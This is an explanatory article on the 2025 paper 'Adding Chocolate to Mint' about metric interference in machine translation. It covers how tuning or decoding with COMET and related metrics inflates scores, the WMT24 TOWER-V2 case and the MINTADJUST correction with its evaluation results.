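# Nuno M. Guerreiro and co-authors on metric interference in machine translation ("Adding Chocolate to Mint", 2025)

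## What metric interference is and where it enters a translation system

Metric interference (MINT) distorts the evaluation of machine translation when developers build or tune a system using an automatic metric, a program that scores translations, and someone then grades the system with the same metric or a related one. The score rises, but part of the rise comes from the metric's errors rather than from better translation. Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) named the problem in *Adding Chocolate to MINT* and gave what they believe is its first formal definition.

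WMT, the yearly Conference on Machine Translation, runs a shared task in which research groups and companies translate the same texts. In 2024, *Preliminary WMT24 Ranking of General MT Systems and LLMs* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2024) ranked the entries by automatic metrics while human raters were still at work; the human ranking was to replace it. One entry, TOWER-V2, came first in the automatic ranking in all 11 language pairs. Its developers had generated many candidate translations of each passage and used COMET, a popular metric, to choose among them. The human raters did not place TOWER-V2 first in every pair. From English into Chinese, for instance, Pombal and colleagues report that the raters' best system was GPT-4, which had come only sixth in the automatic ranking.

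The organisers' formula, AUTORANK, takes two metrics (MetricX-23-XL and CometKiwi-DA-XL), rescales each metric's scores linearly to a range from 1 to the number of competing systems, and averages the results. TOWER-V2 got 1.0, the best possible value, in every language pair, so it led on both metrics everywhere. Kocmi and colleagues had picked two metrics with different underlying neural networks to limit shared bias. They also warned in advance that any system that had used COMET or MetricX during development would get artificially high scores. The organisers repeated this warning a year later in the *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025).

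### The authors and their paper

José Pombal, Nuno M. Guerreiro, Ricardo Rei and André Martins build both metrics and translation systems. All four worked at the translation company Unbabel, three of them also at the Instituto de Telecomunicações and Instituto Superior Técnico in Lisbon, and all four co-wrote the system paper for TOWER-V2. Guerreiro was a joint first author of xCOMET, a metric that scores a translation and marks its errors, and of Tower, the open language model for translation that preceded TOWER-V2. The awkward result at WMT24 came from their own system. This made it unusually easy for them to study, because they knew which metrics the system had used, which outside evaluators often have to guess.

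The paper first appeared as a preprint. The version published in *Transactions of the Association for Computational Linguistics* in October 2025 adds another baseline and a discussion of Goodhart's law.

### How a metric scores a translation

Lexical metrics, the simplest kind, measure how much a machine translation overlaps with a reference, which is a human translation of the same text. BLEU counts matching words and word sequences, while chrF counts matching sequences of characters. Suppose the reference reads "The doctor arrived late" and a system produces "The physician came late". Only two of the four words match, so BLEU gives a low score to a good translation. *xCOMET* (Guerreiro, Rei and colleagues, 2023) cites evidence that lexical scores often disagree with human judgement, but notes that BLEU was still the most widely used metric.

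Developers train a neural metric by adjusting a large pretrained language model until its scores for translations are as close as possible to the ratings people gave them. For xCOMET, Guerreiro and colleagues used about a million ratings on a scale from 0 to 100, then about 176,000 examples built around errors that professional translators had marked as minor, major or critical. As a group, neural metrics, which also include COMET, BLEURT and MetricX, match human judgement much better than BLEU does. But their scores are still predictions, and the mistakes are partly systematic. For example, a phrase that usually appeared in highly rated translations in the training data can lead a metric to give a high score to a translation that doesn't deserve it.

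Besides the translation, BLEURT takes a reference as input, COMET takes a reference and the source text, and COMETKIWI takes only the source text. Scoring without a reference is called quality estimation (QE). It is useful during development because developers can score millions of sentence pairs for which no trusted translation exists.

Many neural metrics are also closely related, so they tend to make the same mistakes. Like earlier metrics, xCOMET was trained on ratings that WMT had collected over the years. Its XL version shares its architecture and pretrained model, XLM-R XL, with the large version of COMETKIWI. MetricX is built on a different model, mT5.

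### Greedy decoding and minimum Bayes risk decoding

A language model writes a translation one word piece at a time, computing a probability for every possible next piece at each step. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely piece. It produces a single translation without using a metric, so its output is a natural baseline in studies of interference.

Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding puts a metric inside the translation process. It goes like this:

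1. The system draws a pool of candidate translations at random, following its own probabilities. Pombal and colleagues drew 20 per source text for their main experiments and excluded any word piece with a probability below 0.02.
2. The metric scores one candidate against another, with the other candidate standing in for the human reference. The system repeats this against all the remaining candidates and averages the scores.
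3. Every candidate goes through the same procedure, and the one with the highest average becomes the translation.

With 20 candidates this takes 380 comparisons; with 100 it takes 9,900. A translation that agrees with most of the others is less likely to contain an unusual error, and Pombal and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which human raters preferred the output of metric-guided decoding to greedy output. But agreement here means agreement according to the metric. If COMET scores some kind of phrasing too highly, candidates with that phrasing win more often than they should, and the same bias then raises the system's score when somebody evaluates it with COMET.

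### The formal definition

Pombal and colleagues write ordinary evaluation as

q = M(x, h(x), r)

Here x is the source text, h the translation system, h(x) its translation and r the reference. M is the metric and q is the score it gives. QE metrics don't use r, and lexical metrics don't use x. The system produces h(x) without using M, so nothing in the system's design steers its output towards M's errors.

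Under metric interference the expression becomes

q = M(x, h(x; M′), r)

M′ is the interfering metric, written after the semicolon to show that the translation now depends on it. It may be M itself, the metric used for grading, or a different metric that is spuriously correlated with M, meaning that the two agree more than their shared agreement with human raters can explain.

Including related metrics in the definition goes against common practice. Developers who have optimised for one metric usually report results on another and treat that as sufficient. This is sound if the two metrics err independently, but Pombal and colleagues doubt that they do in machine translation, because the metrics share so much training data and architecture. In *TOWER-V2*, Rei, Pombal and colleagues (2024) acknowledged the danger, kept the MetricX family out of development and used a MetricX model as their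 main yardstick. MetricX ranked their system first in all 11 language pairs, but human raters did not. Bias that leaked from COMET to MetricX would explain the difference, but so would ordinary error in MetricX, and the rankings alone don't show which was responsible.

### Direct and indirect interference

Interference is direct when a metric is used to choose among finished outputs at test time. MBR decoding is the standard example. For the TOWER-V2 submission, Rei and colleagues drew 100 candidates for each source text and picked one by MBR with COMET-22. They picked another by tuned reranking, which combines the model's probabilities and four QE metrics into a weighted score. They set the weights to maximise COMET-22 on older test data. The reranked translation replaced the MBR one only if all four QE metrics scored it higher. One of those four, COMETKIWI-XL, was also one of the two metrics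 in AUTORANK. So half of the automatic ranking came from a metric that had been used to select the translations being scored, which is the situation Kocmi and colleagues warned about.

In indirect interference, the metric influences the translation only through the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The score becomes q = M(x, h(x; θ(M)), r), where θ(M) denotes weights that depend on the metric.

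The most common route is data filtering. Developers score a large pool of existing translations with a QE metric and train only on the best. This was routine by 2024, and the first Tower model is an example. In *Tower*, Alves, Pombal and colleagues (2024) discarded parallel sentences that fell below a COMETKIWI threshold. For the later instruction-tuning stage, they dropped translation examples that scored under 0.85 with an xCOMET ensemble. They then evaluated the model mainly with COMET-22 and reported xCOMET, COMETKIWI, BLEURT and chrF in an appendix. All the main results used greedy decoding, so no metric selected the outputs, but the filtering still counts as interference under the 2025 paper's definition, even though most of the evidence in *Tower* suggests the model was good.

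Metric interference can also enter a model's weights through preference training, in which a developer uses a metric to pick the better of two translations and trains the model to favour it. The xCOMET paper, by Guerreiro and colleagues, had already listed this among the uses of neural metrics. Alves and colleagues recorded an early sign of trouble in a footnote about ALMA-R, a competitor to their Tower models that had gone through preference training with COMETKIWI and xCOMET. On translations out of English in the WMT23 test set, the larger ALMA-R model scored only slightly below the larger Tower model on COMET-22, 84.46 against 85.14, but the gap between the two families on chrF was more than 7 points. The two metrics use different scales, so these gaps are not directly comparable, but no neural metric showed a gap of that kind. Alves and colleagues suspected that preference training had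 moved ALMA-R's output away from what lexical metrics reward, and they proposed the question for future work.

*Adding Chocolate to MINT* describes preference training as a form of indirect interference, but its experiments cover only data filtering and MBR decoding, so its results should not be extended to preference training. Pombal and colleagues leave other forms of interference to later work, partly because few data sets contain both metric-tuned systems and human ratings of those systems. They cite a 2024 study by Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues, including Guerreiro, that found inflated scores after one kind of preference training.

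Guerreiro and co-authors expected direct interference to distort scores more than indirect interference, and their experiments confirmed this. A plausible reason is that in filtering, the metric's errors affect the choice of training examples and reach a new translation only as far as the model has learned to reproduce them, whereas in MBR decoding the metric picks the translation that will be evaluated. Indirect interference is harder to undo, however. Anyone with access to the system can switch MBR off and compare the result with greedy output, but a version of the model trained on unfiltered data may not exist, or may cost too much to train. A system can also have both kinds of interference. The TOWER-V2 team, for example, had also used COMETKIWI to control the quality of synthetic training documents.

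### Why choosing by a score inflates the score

Metric interference can occur without bad faith or a bad metric. The small calculation below illustrates this and does not come from the paper.

Suppose a candidate's score under some metric A is its true quality plus an error, where the two are independent and each is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The score then has a standard deviation of √2 ≈ 1.41. The largest of 20 independent draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 1.87, so the best-scoring of 20 candidates will on average score 1.87 × 1.41 ≈ 2.64 above the mean of the pool. Quality and error contribute equally to the score's variance, so each accounts for half of this lead on average, or 1.32. An evaluator who relies on A therefore sees an improvement twice as large as the true gain in quality.

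If the evaluator switches to metric B, which had no part in the choice, half the inflation remains. B's error has the same size as A's and correlates 0.5 with it. The winner's average error is 1.32 under A, so it is half that, 0.66, under B. The gain measured with B is therefore 1.32 + 0.66 = 1.98. Only a metric whose errors were uncorrelated with A's would give the true gain of 1.32.

Choosing from more candidates widens the gap between score and quality. With 100 candidates, as in the TOWER-V2 submission, the expected gain under A is about 3.55 in score and 1.77 in quality. A more accurate metric narrows the gap. With 20 candidates and an error half as large, the expected gain is 2.09 in score and 1.67 in quality. These figures can't be converted into COMET points, because real candidates from one system resemble each other and MBR scores them by mutual agreement, but the effects should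 go in the same direction in real systems.

This is a mild form of Goodhart's law, which Pombal and colleagues quote as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". They add that if a field uses the same few benchmarks and metrics for years, those become worse proxies for human preference even if nobody explicitly optimises for them. The problem existed in machine translation long before neural metrics. The paper cites work from 2006 showing that tuning a system for BLEU does not necessarily improve its translations according to human readers.

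In the calculation above, though, quality does rise, but by less than the score. The human evidence on TOWER-V2 is fairly consistent with this. Rei and colleagues had in-house linguists rate 100 samples per language pair, and MBR output scored higher than greedy output, by 88.50 to 85.43 for English to German and 85.47 to 84.11 for English to Chinese. The test was small and the raters worked for the company, but it gives some reason to think that choosing translations with COMET improved them, and that the metrics at WMT24 overstated the improvement.

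However, the steady gain in quality depends on the normal distributions. If a metric occasionally overrates translations by an enormous amount, a wide enough search will find those cases, and the top-scoring candidate may then rank first almost entirely because of error. Pombal and colleagues recount a similar case from 2023, in which Yan and colleagues showed that models optimised for BLEURT can produce absurd translations that BLEURT scores highly.

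## Testing whether a system's scores are inflated

An evaluator who suspects interference can test for it in four steps:

1. List every metric that touched the system at any stage.
2. Score the system with metrics of several kinds, including lexical ones and some that are not on the list.
3. Compare its output, translation by translation, with a baseline that no metric influenced.
4. Ask people to rate both outputs and see which metrics moved with the ratings.

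The list should cover metrics used to filter training data, supply a training signal, pick the best saved version of the model or choose the final translations. It should also include metrics used only to set the weights of other metrics, as Rei and colleagues used COMET-22 when they tuned their reranker. More recently, Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Mending the Holes*, trained translation models with a reward based on MetricX-24 and later used the same MetricX-24 model, this time with references, as one of their evaluators. A reader with a list would give that score less weight than the paper's other scores, which come from xCOMET, a variant of BLEU, a Gemini model used as a judge, and human raters.

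### Earlier evidence

Researchers found inflated scores well before the problem had a name. In *Quality-Aware Decoding for Neural Machine Translation*, Fernandes, Farinhas and colleagues (2022) used COMET-QE, a reference-free version of COMET, to pick the best of 200 candidate translations. From English into Russian, the COMET score rose from 0.536 to 0.621 (on the scale of an older version), while the average human rating fell from 3.62 to 3.25 out of 5. In *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Amrhein and Sennrich (2022) examined the errors in translations chosen by COMET. One translation gave 1980 instead of 1970 as the year a musician left a band. Between German and English, 7.2% of numbers were wrong when a 2020 version of COMET chose the translations and 16.6% with a 2021 version, compared with 4.6% for a metric related to chrF.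 In *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained a model to maximise BLEURT. The model translated 689 of 3,003 English test sentences into the same garbled German hotel review, which scored highly on BLEURT even when the reference was the single letter "a". For their preference training, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2024) used contrastive preference optimisation, which trains a model towards translations with high metric scores.

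### Filtering the training data

To test indirect interference, Pombal and colleagues fine-tuned four copies of Gemma 2B, a small general-purpose language model from Google, each on 80,000 translation examples from a pool of 10 million. The baseline model used a random sample, and the other three each used the examples that one metric (COMETKIWI, xCOMET or MetricX) scored highest without reference translations.

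The selections made with the three metrics overlapped very little. COMETKIWI's selection shared about 3% of examples with each of the others, as a proportion of the combined set. The xCOMET and MetricX selections shared only 0.02%, or about 30 examples. Two random selections of that size would share about 640.

On the English-Chinese test set, each of the three gave its best score to the model trained on its own selection:

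| Training data | chrF | BLEU | COMET | COMETKIWI | xCOMET (QE) | MetricX (QE, lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 24.36 | 21.70 | 76.78 | 67.79 | 69.47 | 3.93 |
| COMETKIWI | 26.57 | 26.16 | 79.28 | 72.99 | 73.23 | 2.59 |
| xCOMET | 26.13 | 24.16 | 77.51 | 68.54 | 74.75 | 3.30 |
| MetricX | 24.04 | 23.07 | 78.74 | 72.08 | 73.81 | 2.44 |

The reference-based versions of xCOMET and MetricX followed the same pattern. Pombal and colleagues conclude that metrics favor systems trained on data selected using those metrics, and say similar conclusions hold for the other language pairs.

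The paper's appendix gives that claim much weaker support. Across English-German, German-English and Chinese-English, the COMETKIWI-filtered model had the best score in 26 of 27 comparisons. In all three pairs, it beat the xCOMET-filtered model on xCOMET and the MetricX-filtered model on the QE version of MetricX. From German into English, filtering with MetricX produced a worse MetricX score than random selection (7.34 against 5.94), and filtering with xCOMET produced a slightly worse xCOMET score than random selection (79.51 against 80.22). These results may reflect some self-preference, but differences in training data quality seem to matter more.

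English-German filtering with xCOMET looks more like real interference. The filtered model beat the baseline on xCOMET by 63.00 to 61.23, but scored lower on five of the nine metrics, including chrF, by 11 points, and COMET, by almost 4. An evaluator who looked only at xCOMET would have reported an improvement. Pombal and colleagues don't explain the lower scores. One possible cause is the strictness of the filter. It kept only 0.8% of the pool, and with a cutoff that high, the metric's errors have a large influence on which examples pass.

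COMETKIWI filtering improved BLEU and chrF in every language pair. Neither metric was trained on the human ratings used for the neural metrics, so these gains are a good reason to think the filtering helped. But no humans rated any of these models, so nobody can say how much of the filtering's lead on the neural metrics reflects better translation.

### Choosing translations with a metric

The metrics' scores diverged more with MBR decoding. Pombal and colleagues used the 7-billion-parameter version of TOWER-V2 to draw 20 candidates per source text, then used COMET, BLEURT, chrF or BLEU to choose among them. From English into Chinese, choosing with COMET raised the COMET score from 87.22 with greedy decoding to 88.38, but lowered chrF from 43.23 to 39.75 and BLEU by more than 4 points.

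Choosing among 20 candidates from the 7-billion-parameter model raised COMET by 1.16 points, more than ten times the gain from moving to the 70-billion-parameter model. With greedy decoding in both cases, the larger model scored only 0.10 points higher on COMET and 0.43 higher on chrF. Pombal and colleagues cite a conversion by Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues that implies people would prefer the higher-scoring system more than 90% of the time after a gain this large, but they add that interference probably makes this estimate too high.

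A good paraphrase also lowers chrF, so the fall in chrF does not prove that the translations got worse. Pombal and colleagues acknowledge that lexical metrics may be biased against output chosen by a neural metric. But when COMET and chrF move this far in opposite directions, at least one of them is measuring the change in quality poorly.

English-Chinese is also the most extreme of the four language pairs. In the other three, choosing with COMET raised the COMET score by 0.74 to 1.31 points and lowered chrF by only 0.93 to 1.25.

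With 50 candidates instead of 20, the COMET score for English into Chinese rose further, to 88.72, and chrF recovered slightly, to 40.35. Lexical scores improved with the larger pool whichever metric was used to select the translation, perhaps because averaging over more stand-in references made each candidate's score less noisy.

Language models that act as judges have the same problem. Pombal and colleagues tested two on Chinese-to-English translation, InstructScore and Prometheus 2, an open model built for evaluation. When Prometheus chose the translations, its own average score rose from 3.54 to 4.06, while COMET fell from 81.58 to 80.78 and chrF from 49.80 to 46.99. When InstructScore chose them, its own score rose from −6.07 to −4.86, and COMET and chrF fell again. Each judge also scored the other's choices slightly above greedy output, so adding a second judge would not have revealed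 the disagreement with the translation metrics. The test covered only one language pair and two fairly small judges, and no human rated the results.

### Comparing translation by translation

Averages over a whole test set can't show whether every translation shifted a little or a few shifted a lot. To find out, the evaluator computes for each source text i the difference between the chosen translation and the baseline translation, once with COMET and once with chrF, and fits a line through the results:

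ΔCOMETᵢ = a + b · ΔchrFᵢ

The intercept a is the average gain in COMET for translations whose chrF score did not change. As a baseline, the evaluator also needs to compare two systems that did not use a metric to choose their outputs.

As their normal case, Pombal and colleagues compared the 70-billion- and 7-billion-parameter TOWER-V2 models, both with greedy decoding. From English into Chinese, COMET and chrF moved in the same direction for more than 70% of translations. When they compared COMET-based MBR with greedy output from the smaller model, the two metrics still moved together for about 63% of translations. But COMET alone improved for about 33%, and a chrF change of zero corresponded to a gain of almost 2 COMET points.

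Some of that 33% would have appeared anyway, since the metrics disagreed on up to 30% of translations in the normal case. The direction of the disagreement is more telling. Under MBR, almost all of it favours COMET, and the rest covers only about 4% of translations. The intercept can also rise because of a real improvement, if COMET picks a better translation that matches the reference no more closely than before.

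Even so, the comparison helps an evaluator choose which translations to read. Someone with time to read 50 could start with those where COMET rose and chrF fell, and check them for wrong numbers and names like those Amrhein and Sennrich found.

### Checking against human ratings

To check against human judgement, Pombal and colleagues used the English-Chinese results of WMT24, which include human ratings. They took the 70-billion-parameter TOWER-V2 with COMET-based MBR as the system affected by interference and GPT-4, the raters' favourite in this language pair, as the unbiased one. They compared each translation by either system with those of four other entries that they were sure had not used COMET, and computed the differences in COMET score and in human score. As in the comparison of COMET with chrF, the relation between the two scores differed between the systems, with TOWER-V2 scoring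 higher on COMET than its human ratings would suggest.

This evidence is weaker than it appears because it compares two different models. COMET might overrate TOWER-V2's style even with greedy decoding, for instance because TOWER-V2's developers had also used COMETKIWI to filter data. Choosing GPT-4 because raters liked it best also biases the comparison, since the winner of a human evaluation will tend to have high human scores relative to its COMET score. The right comparison would have the same people rate TOWER-V2's translations with and without MBR.

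Fernandes and colleagues made that kind of comparison in 2022 with older translation models. Their baseline was beam search, which, like greedy decoding, relies only on the model's own probabilities. MBR with COMET raised the COMET score in all four of their settings. Human ratings rose significantly in the two settings with small models, from 3.68 to 3.79 in English-German and from 3.92 to 4.05 in English-French. With the two large models, human ratings hardly changed despite the higher COMET scores, going from 4.28 to 4.27 in English-German and from 3.62 to 3.66 in English-Russian.

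In later work, the in-house linguists who rated TOWER-V2 preferred its MBR output, but Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024), in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, found that MBR decoding with a single metric did not generally improve on greedy output.

### Whether related metrics are inflated too

Pombal and colleagues base their warning against switching to a related metric on a third comparison, in which BLEURT was used to choose the translations and COMET to evaluate them. For a given change in chrF, the COMET score again rose more than in the normal case, though less than when COMET was used to choose the translations. But the average COMET score from English into Chinese fell slightly, from 87.22 to 87.06. "Inflated" here therefore means higher than the change in chrF would suggest, and an inflated score can still be lower than the baseline's.

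They also measured how closely the metrics agree when they rank different translations of the same source text. If overall correlation determined how far inflation spreads, the metrics most correlated with COMET should gain most when COMET chooses. They don't, as the English-Chinese results show:

| Metric | Correlation with COMET | Change, 20 candidates | Change, 50 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
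| BLEURT | 0.75 | −0.34 | −0.01 |
| MetricX | 0.69 | −0.10 (better) | −0.14 (better) |
| chrF | 0.67 | −3.48 | −2.88 |
| xCOMET | 0.62 | +0.68 | +1.09 |
| COMETKIWI | 0.56 | +0.72 | +0.96 |
| MetricX (QE) | 0.47 | −0.17 (better) | −0.19 (better) |
| xCOMET (QE) | 0.41 | +1.27 | +1.65 |

The metrics use different scales, so the direction of each change is more informative than its size. BLEURT has the highest correlation with COMET but falls slightly, while xCOMET without references has the lowest and rises. The fall in BLEURT is a minor exception, since it almost disappears with 50 candidates and BLEURT rises in the other three language pairs. The contrast between chrF and COMETKIWI is harder to dismiss, as chrF drops sharply despite being more correlated with COMET than COMETKIWI is.

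Two metrics can correlate because both are right or because both make the same mistakes, and overall correlation doesn't distinguish between these causes. Only shared mistakes spread inflation from one metric to the other. Suppose, as in the earlier calculation, that a score is true quality plus an error and that quality has a standard deviation of 1. Two metrics will have an overall correlation of 0.75 if their errors have a standard deviation of 1 and correlate at 0.5, but also if their errors are independent and have a standard deviation of about 0.58. Half of the inflation in one metric carries over to the other in the first case, and none does in the second. The correlation of 0.75 between COMET and BLEURT is consistent with either case.

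To distinguish shared error from real improvement, an evaluator could remove the part of each metric's scores that human ratings explain, then correlate what is left across metrics. Pombal and colleagues did not report such a calculation. Most neural metrics rose together when COMET chose the translations. Shared error would produce this pattern, but so would a real improvement that chrF and BLEU do not capture.

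Even metrics with different underlying models can share errors. Liu and colleagues cite an English sentence that was translated into Korean instead of Chinese. Without a reference, xCOMET gave the translation 97.90 out of 100, and MetricX gave it −2.36 on a scale from −25 to 0, where 0 is perfect. chrF would have revealed the mistake, because the Korean text shares almost no characters with a Chinese reference.

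Other errors affect only one metric. When Yan and colleagues trained their English-German model on BLEURT until it produced hotel reviews, its BLEURT score rose by 15%, but its COMET score fell below zero. Their results suggest that a second metric is more likely to expose the problem if it is built on a different pretrained model, because metrics that shared one tended to rise and fall together during training.

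## Correcting the scores with MINTADJUST

MINTADJUST, the correction that Pombal and colleagues propose, estimates the scores the interfering metric would have given the submitted translations under normal conditions. An evaluator who finds interference could instead ask the developers for greedy output and score that, but this would evaluate a different system and miss any improvement from metric-guided decoding. MINTADJUST relies on the paper's finding that interference changes how one metric's scores relate to another's. An evaluator who knows how COMET usually relates to several other metrics can estimate a COMET score from the other metrics' scores.

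The procedure has five steps:

1. Name the interfering metric. For TOWER-V2 at WMT24, this was COMET.
2. Collect translations of the test set from one or more systems that this metric did not influence. The main experiment used TOWER-V2's own greedy translations.
3. Score those translations with the interfering metric and with several others, here chrF, COMETKIWI, xCOMET and MetricX.
4. For each language pair, train a regressor (a program that predicts a number) to predict the interfering metric's score from the others.
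5. Score the affected system's translations with the other metrics, and use the regressor's prediction in place of the interfering metric's own score.

MINTADJUST can use any regression method, and Pombal and colleagues chose a random forest of 1,000 decision trees. Each tree sorts translations into at most 16 groups using up to four yes-or-no questions, such as whether a translation's xCOMET score is above 85. The tree's prediction is the average COMET score of the training translations in that group, and the forest averages the predictions of all its trees. Pombal and colleagues kept the trees shallow to avoid overfitting and did not tune the settings. In the experiment, they ran the forest on every system's translations, including those of TOWER-V2's rivals, so that each comparison was between two predicted scores.

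Suppose MBR decoding with COMET produced translation A, and another system, which used no metric, produced translation B.

| | COMET | xCOMET | chrF | Average COMET of greedy translations with similar xCOMET and chrF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation A | 90 | 88 | 40 | 86 |
| Translation B | 87 | 90 | 47 | 88 |

On raw COMET, A leads by 3 points. The last column is roughly what a forest would predict, and there B leads by 2.

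### What the correction needs and what it leaves in

The main practical advantage of MINTADJUST is that it needs no human ratings. An evaluator can train it directly on the test set, in any language pair that the metrics cover. The evaluator must, however, know which metric interfered and have translations that this metric did not influence.

The correction is incomplete because interference also inflates the other metrics. In the invented example, suppose MBR had also raised A's xCOMET score from 86 to 88. If greedy translations with an xCOMET score of 86 and the same chrF score average 85 on COMET, the adjusted score of 86 is still 1 point too high. Pombal and colleagues acknowledge this and hope that combining many metrics dilutes the bias of each. The problem applied at WMT24, where one of the four inputs, COMETKIWI, was closely related to a metric that had helped choose some of TOWER-V2's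 submitted translations.

MINTADJUST also estimates what COMET scores would be without interference, which is not the same as estimating human judgement. If COMET overrates TOWER-V2 even with greedy decoding, perhaps because of the COMETKIWI-filtered training data, the forest learns to overrate it too.

The adjustment can also make scores too low. The forest relies on the other metrics, so the adjusted score misses any real improvement that only COMET detects. Because every prediction is an average of COMET scores from the training translations, no adjusted score can be higher than the best score among them. This limits inflation, but it would also hide the advantage of a system that really was better than anything in the training set.

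### How to judge a correction

Pombal and colleagues tested whether adjusted scores are better by comparing them with the human ratings from WMT24, which cover 11 language pairs. At the system level, they used soft pairwise accuracy (SPA). Thompson, Mathur and colleagues (2024) introduced SPA in *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics*, and WMT adopted it the same year for its own comparison of metrics.

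SPA starts from a p-value for each pair of systems. For each test sentence, the evaluator randomly swaps or keeps the two systems' scores, then recomputes the difference between their averages, and repeats this 1,000 times. The p-value is the share of these shuffles that give the first system a lead at least as large as its real one. A value near 0 means the scores clearly favour the first system, a value near 1 means they clearly favour the second, and 0.5 means a tie. The evaluator computes one p-value from the human ratings (pʰ) and one from the metric (pᵐ), and then

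SPA = average over system pairs of 1 − |pʰ − pᵐ|

Thompson and colleagues averaged over all pairs of systems, but Pombal and colleagues kept only the pairs that include TOWER-V2, because its position was the one in doubt.

Suppose a metric scores TOWER-V2 clearly above its two rivals, so pᵐ is 0 for both pairs. Human raters also score it clearly above the first rival (pʰ = 0) but clearly below the second (pʰ = 1). The metric gets 1 for the first pair and 0 for the second, so its SPA is 0.5. If the raters had found TOWER-V2 and the second rival equally good (pʰ = 0.5), the metric would have gotten 0.5 for that pair, and its SPA would have been 0.75.

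At the instance level, which compares single translations, the measure is pairwise accuracy, the share of comparisons in which the metric gives the higher score to the translation that the raters preferred. If raters give TOWER-V2's version of a sentence 80 and the rivals' versions 70 and 90, a metric that ranks TOWER-V2's version first is right once and wrong once, so its accuracy is again 0.5. When the raters give two translations the same score, the metric is right only if it also ties them, which most neural metrics rarely do. This partly explains why most of the instance-level averages below are under 0.5, although the metrics do better than guessing. The rule slightly favours xCOMET and MetricX, which give more tied scores to perfect translations, but Pombal and colleagues reached similar conclusions when they ignored ties.

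### Results over all language pairs

The comparison includes three ways of combining metrics. AUTORANK is the WMT organisers' formula, rebuilt from the same four metrics that MINTADJUST uses. It rescales each system's average score, so it can't score individual translations. Pombal and colleagues therefore added a variant, AUTORANK-Ins, which rescales each translation's score before averaging.

The third is METAMETRICS-MT, which learns to combine metrics from human ratings. In *MetaMetrics-MT*, Anugraha, Kuwanto and colleagues (2024) built the original as a weighted sum of metrics and tuned the weights on three years of WMT ratings. Tuning gave MetricX a weight of 1, xCOMET 0.27, COMET 0.21 and six other metrics 0. The tuned version had the highest overall score among the reference-based metrics in their WMT24 comparison. Pombal and colleagues tested a rebuilt version that uses the same kind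 of random forest and the same four metrics as MINTADJUST, and they trained it on human ratings from WMT23. Leaving out COMET is sensible here, but the results are weak evidence of how the original would perform.

The "strong rivals" in the table are GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all of them leading models in 2024.

| Method | SPA, all rivals | SPA, strong rivals | Instance accuracy, all rivals | Instance accuracy, strong rivals |
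|---|---|---|---|---|
| chrF | 0.5958 | 0.4556 | 0.4548 | 0.4328 |
| COMETKIWI | 0.8219 | 0.6476 | 0.4716 | 0.4345 |
| xCOMET | 0.8199 | 0.6476 | 0.4968 | 0.4510 |
| MetricX | 0.8219 | 0.6522 | 0.4868 | 0.4385 |
| COMET, uncorrected | 0.8277 | 0.6775 | 0.4955 | 0.4458 |
| AUTORANK | 0.8199 | 0.6476 | – | – |
| METAMETRICS-MT (rebuilt) | 0.8080 | 0.6506 | 0.4434 | 0.4115 |
| AUTORANK-Ins | 0.8190 | 0.6757 | **0.4978** | 0.4509 |
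| MINTADJUST | **0.8278** | **0.6846** | 0.4956 | **0.4551** |

Across all rivals, correcting COMET raised SPA from 0.8277 to 0.8278, which is no practical improvement. Thompson and colleagues note that SPA varies slightly from run to run because the shuffles are random. In a language pair with ten rivals, a change of about 0.015 in a single p-value would erase the gain, and a p-value near 0.5 can easily change that much with 1,000 shuffles.

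The gain is larger against strong rivals, from 0.6775 to 0.6846. Pombal and colleagues emphasise this comparison because it determines which system counts as the best available. MINTADJUST also has the best average system-level rank across language pairs, 2.45 against all rivals and 1.55 against strong ones, compared with 3.00 and 2.18 for COMET.

The instance-level results are mixed. Over all rivals, AUTORANK-Ins leads and MINTADJUST is practically level with uncorrected COMET, though MINTADJUST's average rank (3.27) is slightly worse than those of COMET (3.00) and xCOMET (3.18). Against strong rivals, MINTADJUST is more accurate than COMET in eight of the 11 language pairs, with the largest gain in English-Chinese (from 0.4934 to 0.5271). It scores highest of all the methods in only two pairs, English-Spanish and English-Hindi.

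Perhaps the most surprising result is that uncorrected COMET matched the raters' ranking of TOWER-V2 at least as well as xCOMET, MetricX or COMETKIWI did, even though COMET had been used to choose TOWER-V2's translations. Switching to another neural metric, the usual remedy, would therefore not have helped here.

Several methods have exactly the same SPA. When a metric puts TOWER-V2 clearly ahead of every rival, every pᵐ is 0 and SPA depends only on the human ratings, so all such metrics get the same score, however good or bad their other judgements are. This would explain the repeated values of 0.8199 and 0.6476, and it is consistent with TOWER-V2's first place in every automatic ranking. If this explanation is right, an evaluator could get 0.8199 by declaring TOWER-V2 the clear winner everywhere without scoring anything, and MINTADJUST's score is 0.0079 higher than that.

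### Results by language pair

Pombal and colleagues report that MINTADJUST outperforms all baselines in five of the 11 language pairs, comes second in four and third in two. The SPA scores for the individual pairs, given in the table, are less impressive.

| Language pair | COMET, all rivals | MINTADJUST, all rivals | COMET, strong rivals | MINTADJUST, strong rivals | chrF, strong rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
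| English-German | 0.8912 | 0.8937 | 0.7543 | 0.7577 | 0.3443 |
| English-Spanish | 0.6941 | 0.7061 | 0.5837 | 0.5847 | 0.4163 |
| English-Czech | 0.9983 | 0.9983 | 0.9960 | 0.9960 | 0.0193 |
| English-Russian | 0.9161 | 0.9163 | 0.9847 | 0.9847 | 0.0357 |
| English-Ukrainian | 0.8138 | 0.7154 | 0.7317 | 0.7317 | 0.2720 |
| English-Icelandic | 0.7781 | 0.7781 | 0.5015 | 0.5015 | 0.9985 |
| English-Japanese | 0.5477 | 0.6023 | 0.3013 | 0.3160 | 0.6993 |
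| English-Chinese | 0.9017 | 0.8995 | 0.7903 | 0.7903 | 0.2883 |
| English-Hindi | 0.9162 | 0.9346 | 0.9243 | 0.9243 | 0.4050 |
| Czech-Ukrainian | 0.8999 | 0.9032 | 0.6663 | 0.6773 | 0.7440 |
| Japanese-Chinese | 0.7472 | 0.7582 | 0.2183 | 0.2660 | 0.7883 |

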